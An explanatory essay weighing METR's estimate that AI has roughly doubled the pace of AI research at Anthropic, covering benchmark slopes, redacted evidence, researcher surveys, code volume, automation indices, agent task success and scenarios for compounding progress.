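The main public evidence is AECI, Anthropic's internal version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, on which steady progress appears as a roughly straight line. METR compared the line's slope before and after October 2025 and found that the later slope was 1.9 times as steep, with a 95 per cent interval of 1.5 to 2.8. At the later rate, Anthropic would make about as much progress in one year as it previously made in two.

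If equal gains in score stand for equal multiples of some underlying ability, this change means that an ability that had been growing threefold a year would now grow about eightfold. But nobody has shown that a point represents the same multiple at the top of the scale as it does lower down.

The result also depends on how METR analysed the scores. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that other reasonable choices gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9 times. At 1.1, there would be almost no acceleration to explain. When METR included models from all developers, it got 1.4.

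METR suggests that the gap between 1.4 and 1.9 may exist because Anthropic's early scores are too low, or because its models are less closely tuned to benchmarks than other companies' models. METR also lists reasons why Anthropic's growth between 2023 and 2025 may have been unusually slow, which would make later growth look faster by comparison. If the earlier slope should have been 36 per cent steeper, the same recent progress would give an acceleration of 1.4 instead of 1.9.

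In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Ramez Naam attributes much of the acceleration in Anthropic's public record to catching up with its rivals. This is a good reason not to apply the 1.9 figure to the whole industry. But the pooled figure of 1.4 may be too low for the industry, because METR's assessment covered only Anthropic, and other companies presumably have unreleased models too.

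### The unreleased models

One large jump can make scores rise quickly for a year before progress returns to its old pace. According to thezvi, someone looking only at released models could argue that this happened with Claude Mythos Preview, a model from early 2026.

Forecasting AI Futures' *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* examines that jump. Eight months of progress in two is a gain of six months over the trend, which alone would raise the average pace over a year to 1.5 times the trend. The essay suggests that Mythos may have been a larger model, trained with more compute than the trend would imply, or that Anthropic may have tuned it to the company's internal benchmarks. If size was the reason, later models might return to a slower pace.

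The estimated pace rose when METR added later models, but it should have fallen if Mythos had been a single jump. Anthropic gave 1.7 in the technical document for its Haiku 5.5 model, and METR got 1.9 mainly because it included newer models that the company had not released, as Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) explains. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* lists the three newest models, which METR calls Model 2, Model 3 and Model 4. Anthropic finished training them in July, in August to September, and in September to October.

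Most of the estimated acceleration therefore does not depend on the newest models. The argument against a single jump does depend on them, and it uses only a few models, which Anthropic scored with its own index. Nobody outside the company can repeat the tests.

The index also mostly covers tasks whose results are easy to check, which is one reason METR thinks it may overstate the acceleration. METR adds that AECI may instead understate the acceleration, because it has sometimes grown more slowly than the models' real-world effects.

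### Compute, spending and AI

METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration, and its detailed figures on training compute put it in a good position to check. Anthropic's training runs may well have kept growing, but growth at the old rate would only have continued the earlier trend.

Other inputs could still have grown faster, including staff, data and compute for experiments. Naam reports that the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano attribute much of the acceleration to faster growth in spending and other inputs, but leave open how much came from AI. If they are right, Anthropic may have made its extra progress largely by spending more, and the faster pace would be hard to maintain once budgets grew more slowly.

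Their explanation and METR's partly overlap, because a company that buys ten times as much work from AI agents is both spending more and having AI do its research. An intelligence explosion depends on whether each dollar spent on agents buys more research as the agents improve, and neither the AECI scores nor total spending can show that.

METR guesses that AI causes most of the current acceleration, perhaps about 80 per cent, but calls this very uncertain. If progress is twice as fast as before and AI accounts for 80 per cent of the increase, progress without AI would be about 1.2 times the old rate. AI would therefore make progress about 1.7 times as fast as it would otherwise be. METR thinks other causes probably played a large part when the acceleration began in late 2025, and that AI's share has grown since.

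### What Anthropic removed

METR gave Anthropic a full version of about 100 pages, and Anthropic had the right to remove anything not already public. It removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, including the analysis of what might slow future progress. METR kept the right to disclose the removals and to state whether its conclusions depended on the missing material, as several of the most important ones do.

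Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, defended the cuts in a statement that ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reproduces. He accepted that the cuts make METR's work harder to check, but said details of what was driving the speed-up were commercially sensitive and might help others go faster. He wrote that many of METR's conclusions match his own and that "it's hard to say exactly how much" AI is speeding up the research.

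METR admits that the public has to rely on its judgement much more than is ideal. Secrecy is part of the reason, but even METR's and Anthropic's researchers, who had the evidence, were unsure how to combine it. METR took no payment, though it used free access to Anthropic's models. Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public, so it had reasons to appear fast-moving to investors and safe to everyone else.

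Anthropic's own statements have moved towards METR's estimate. According to Benzinga (2026), the company said in its August risk report that it did not yet believe AI had doubled the speed of its research, but that it had become less confident of this because its most concrete tests no longer registered further gains. About six weeks before METR's assessment came out, the company put the speed-up at 1.5 times or more in its documentation for Opus 5.5. It put the figure at 1.7 times in the Haiku 5.5 document.

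In a separate review of the August report, *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agrees that the models of 15 July posed little risk of catastrophe but thinks they may already have crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. METR found that the public report "overall understates the level of acceleration", according to the Associated Press story *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*, published by KSL.

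Anthropic's current safety policy sets a threshold that is met when progress runs, or is expected to run, at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to the research, and automation is a plausible cause. In the prospectus for its share sale, Anthropic wrote that it "may imminently meet" this threshold. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) thinks the company already has. She works at METR but took no part in the assessment and has not seen the full version. McCandlish promised that Anthropic would publish its own analysis within weeks, including where it stands against the policy.

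### How much faster the researchers would have to be

Cotra argues that if AI has doubled the pace of progress, it must have sped up researchers by much more than that. Progress comes from both better software and more training compute. If each had supplied half of it, and compute is still growing at the same rate, software would have to improve three times as fast for total progress to double. If software had supplied two-thirds, it would have to improve two and a half times as fast.

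Cotra also assumes that labour and experimental compute matter equally in improving software, and that labour can partly replace experiments. Software progress then rises with the square root of labour, so tripling its speed takes nine times as much labour. The table applies this reasoning to several speed-ups, with software supplying half of total progress.

| Speed-up of researchers | Speed-up of software progress | Speed-up of total progress |
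|---|---|---|
| 2 times | 1.4 times | 1.2 times |
| 4 times | 2.0 times | 1.5 times |
| 6 times | 2.4 times | 1.7 times |
| 12 times | 3.5 times | 2.2 times |

These figures don't account for faster research using up the easy ideas sooner. Allowing for that, Cotra guesses that researchers must now be about ten times as fast. She means this literally, as if each researcher lived through ten days for every calendar day. That would help more than having ten times as many researchers, because people often have to wait for one another.

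Anthropic's employees give similar numbers. In informal polls, they reported being about 12 times as productive with the newest internal model as they would be without AI, and about half that with Mythos 5 a few months earlier. Cotra finds the agreement surprisingly good. But it adds little support because METR considers the polls very weak evidence. People put little effort into their answers, and a company does not speed up as much as its individual employees do. In its May review of an earlier Anthropic risk report, METR (2026) had already criticised a staff survey for its sample size, framing and coarse questions, and cited earlier research showing that people struggle to answer such questions accurately.

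There was an earlier dispute about what such numbers mean. Anthropic took seriously an estimate that Mythos Preview had made its staff four times as productive. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* takes this to mean that Anthropic would be equally happy to keep its AI or to give it up for technical staff who got four hours of work done in every hour, including meetings and thinking. The essay calls this very unlikely. By the table's arithmetic, a real fourfold speed-up would have made total progress 1.5 times as fast.

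OpenAI asked its researchers what they would give up to keep their best coding agents for three months, a question that is harder to answer carelessly. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* reports that the median answer was 40 per cent of their team's staff or, in a separate question, 30 per cent of its compute. A team that would be equally happy with 60 per cent of its people plus agents, or all its people without them, values having the agents as much as having a workforce about 1.7 times as large. That multiple is far below 12, and Cotra's tenfold speed-up would be worth more than ten times the people. The two companies use different models and asked different questions, so the gap is mainly a reason to distrust surveys of either kind.

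### Lines of code

Records of code don't depend on people's estimates of their own productivity. In the second quarter of 2026, Anthropic's engineers each added about eight times as much code a day to the company's software as they had between 2021 and 2024. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* calls this "almost certainly an overstatement of the true productivity gain", because it measures the quantity of code, not its quality. An AI might write 400 lines where an engineer would have written 100, and much of a researcher's work isn't coding.

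Thomas Kwa (2026) estimated how much research the extra code represents. If each line is as useful and as compact as before, every standard economic model he tried implies that coding agents alone have more than doubled researchers' output. For example, if output rises with the cube root of the amount of code, eight times the code gives twice the output. Others at METR disagree with his assumptions. Even if researchers' speed had doubled, that would multiply total progress by only about 1.2 by Cotra's method, so an eightfold increase in code is much weaker evidence that the pace of progress has doubled than it may appear.

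### The work that Claude leads

Anthropic's R&D Automation Index measures how much of the company's AI research is automated. It rates work from AL0, where AI has no part, to AL5, where AI does everything alone. At AL4, AI "leads", meaning it can complete most of a task from a general instruction while people supervise. The share of work at AL4 rose from under 1 per cent in February 2026 to 26 per cent in August, according to Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work*. AI at least collaborated in more than 90 per cent of the work, and no area had reached AL5.

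Companies have no standard way to make these ratings, and Anthropic acknowledges the risk of using AI to assess work done by AI. The index is also a poor measure of speed. If 26 per cent of the work took people no time and the rest took as long as before, research would be only about 1.35 times as fast. The real gain could be larger, because AI also helps with the rest, or smaller, if people spend a lot of time checking the 26 per cent.

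Benjamin Todd, founder of the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, extrapolated Anthropic's figures and concluded that Claude would lead the company's research by mid-2027 and might do nearly all of it by the end of that year. The date depends heavily on which curve is fitted to the figures. A straight line from 1 per cent in February through 26 per cent in August reaches 51 per cent in February 2027, while an S-curve through the same two points reaches 92 per cent. Using either curve means assuming that the remaining work is no different in kind from the work Claude took over first.

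### Real tasks at OpenAI and Google

In the same November update, OpenAI reports how often its agents complete real research tasks without help. Between March and October 2026, their estimated success rate rose from 23 to 46 per cent on tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13 to 35 per cent on tasks that would take four to eight hours. By type of work, agents succeeded 79 per cent of the time at monitoring training runs, 35 per cent at launching them, and 25 per cent at writing the code that runs finished models.

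In October the agents did better on four-to-eight-hour tasks than they had in March on tasks half as long, so the length of task they complete about a quarter of the time must have more than doubled in seven months. They still failed at most tasks of either length. The figures could understate progress if researchers gave the agents harder work as they improved.

Naam thinks such data undermine forecasts based on benchmarks. He calculates that agents succeed 80 per cent of the time only on tasks of up to about 16 minutes at OpenAI and 9 minutes at Google. The OpenAI figure includes an upward adjustment for unclear or impossible tasks and faulty tools. Forecasters often convert a model's ECI score into METR's time horizon, which gives horizons 33 times as long as Naam's figure for OpenAI and 41 times as long as his figure for Google. He also finds that the gap widened between June and October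 because OpenAI's horizon grew much more slowly than the forecasts implied.

Part of the gap comes from how people define the length of a task. METR times people with general programming skills, and an expert who knows the project may be up to ten times faster. That would still leave a threefold or fourfold gap. Naam's choice of an 80 per cent success rate also matters. At OpenAI, agents complete nearly half of the tasks that take two to four hours, so the 16-minute horizon mostly reflects how often they fail at tasks of every length. An agent that often fails is a poor replacement for a researcher, but it can still save a lot of time if it is easy to notice a failure and retry the task.

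Naam's argument is therefore strong against forecasts that AI will soon do months of research unaided. It is weaker against METR's estimate. Anthropic's staff told METR that AI speeds up research mainly by assisting people rather than by working alone, and a success rate for unaided work leaves out most of that assistance. But if the agents remain unreliable, that will limit the speed-up, because people will still have to catch their failures.

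The cost of this help is rising quickly. At list prices, the median OpenAI researcher used $2,400 worth of AI a day in October, 62 per cent more than in September. Over 250 working days, that would come to $600,000. The researcher at the 90th percentile used $23,000 a day, more than double the September figure. OpenAI doesn't pay list prices for its own AI, but the growth fits Imas and Garicano's view that companies are putting much more into research to get the extra progress.

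### Tasks that need judgement

Researchers also have to decide which experiments are worth doing and what the results mean, and a computer can't easily check such decisions. METR added tasks that involve these decisions to its public tests in November. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) tested publicly available models in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, whose full title adds that the capabilities "are getting harder to measure".

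Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), citing an article in MIT Technology Review, reports that when models designed new tests of AI for one task, METR's researchers considered none of the tests useful. In another task, models scored philosophical arguments and did worse than people. On coding and other work that a program can check, the models kept improving exponentially, including on new tasks much longer than METR's earlier ones. Sayash Kapoor welcomed the more open-ended tests and said he was not surprised that models did poorly on them.

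Training probably explains much of the contrast. Developers can automatically reward a model for writing a program that works, but it may take months to find out whether a research direction was good. If judgement improves slowly, it could hold back the rest of research. Two kinds of task are too few to establish this, and METR tested released models, which may be weaker than the ones Anthropic's researchers use. METR did expect, based on its time at Anthropic, that AI working alone would soon contribute more.

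### A faster pace and a compounding one

An acceleration of 1.9 times over one year could be followed by very different futures. The table shows three ways to reach that average and how much progress the following year would bring if each pattern continued. Progress is measured in years of progress at the old rate.

| Pattern from October 2025 | Progress in the first year | Progress in the second year |
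|---|---|---|
| One large jump, then the old pace | 1.9 | 1.0 |
| A constant faster pace | 1.9 | 1.9 |
| A pace that rises steadily from 1 to 2.8 | 1.9 | 3.7 |

The newest models' scores are evidence against the first pattern. METR mentions signs that some growth rates have risen further in recent months, which would support the third pattern, but most of the evidence is not public. Anthropic's measurements are therefore fairly good evidence that an acceleration has begun at the company, moderate evidence that AI is the main cause, and weak evidence about whether the acceleration will compound.

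AI would have to keep improving even to hold progress at a constant 1.9 times the old rate. Cotra points out that faster research uses up the easier ideas sooner, while Anthropic can hire people only about as fast as before. A loop with returns to research below 1 could produce a large speed-up that fades after a year or two, and its scores so far might look much like those of a loop with returns above 1.

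METR's result bears on the dispute over experiments. If scarce compute strictly limited research, speeding up researchers would have made almost no difference. METR's estimate of AI's contribution is hard to reconcile with that, unless Anthropic's compute for experiments also grew much faster than before. METR saw no sign that compute, data or a lack of new ideas would prevent further progress over the next 12 months, but it has little confidence in this because its view of these limits changed several times as it received more data.

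Like the tests that Burtsev criticised, the company figures don't measure how much a better model speeds up work on its successor. Anthropic finished training Models 2, 3 and 4 within about four months, but those dates would measure generation time only if each model had helped substantially to build the next, which the dates alone don't show.

Forecasters have nevertheless changed their expectations a good deal. Cotra calls the assessment the most important news about AI risk in the last couple of years. She calculates that if the acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year. Most outside researchers, including the team behind *AI 2027*, had projected a much later date. Thezvi estimates that AI research is already several months ahead of that scenario, but he changed his own forecast only slightly because he had expected something similar. Naam finds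 that the same scenario overestimates the length of real research tasks AI can do by a factor of more than 100. Both could be right, because a company's research can speed up on schedule while its agents remain much less independent than in the scenario.

Repeating METR's measurement in April 2027 would help to distinguish the three patterns. Over the six months from October 2026, the average pace would be about 1.0 after a single jump, 1.9 if it stayed constant, and 3.3 if it kept rising steadily. The estimate would be rough, because six months may bring only a few new models. Whoever repeats the measurement would also need access to unreleased models, because the six months would be over by the time Anthropic released them.
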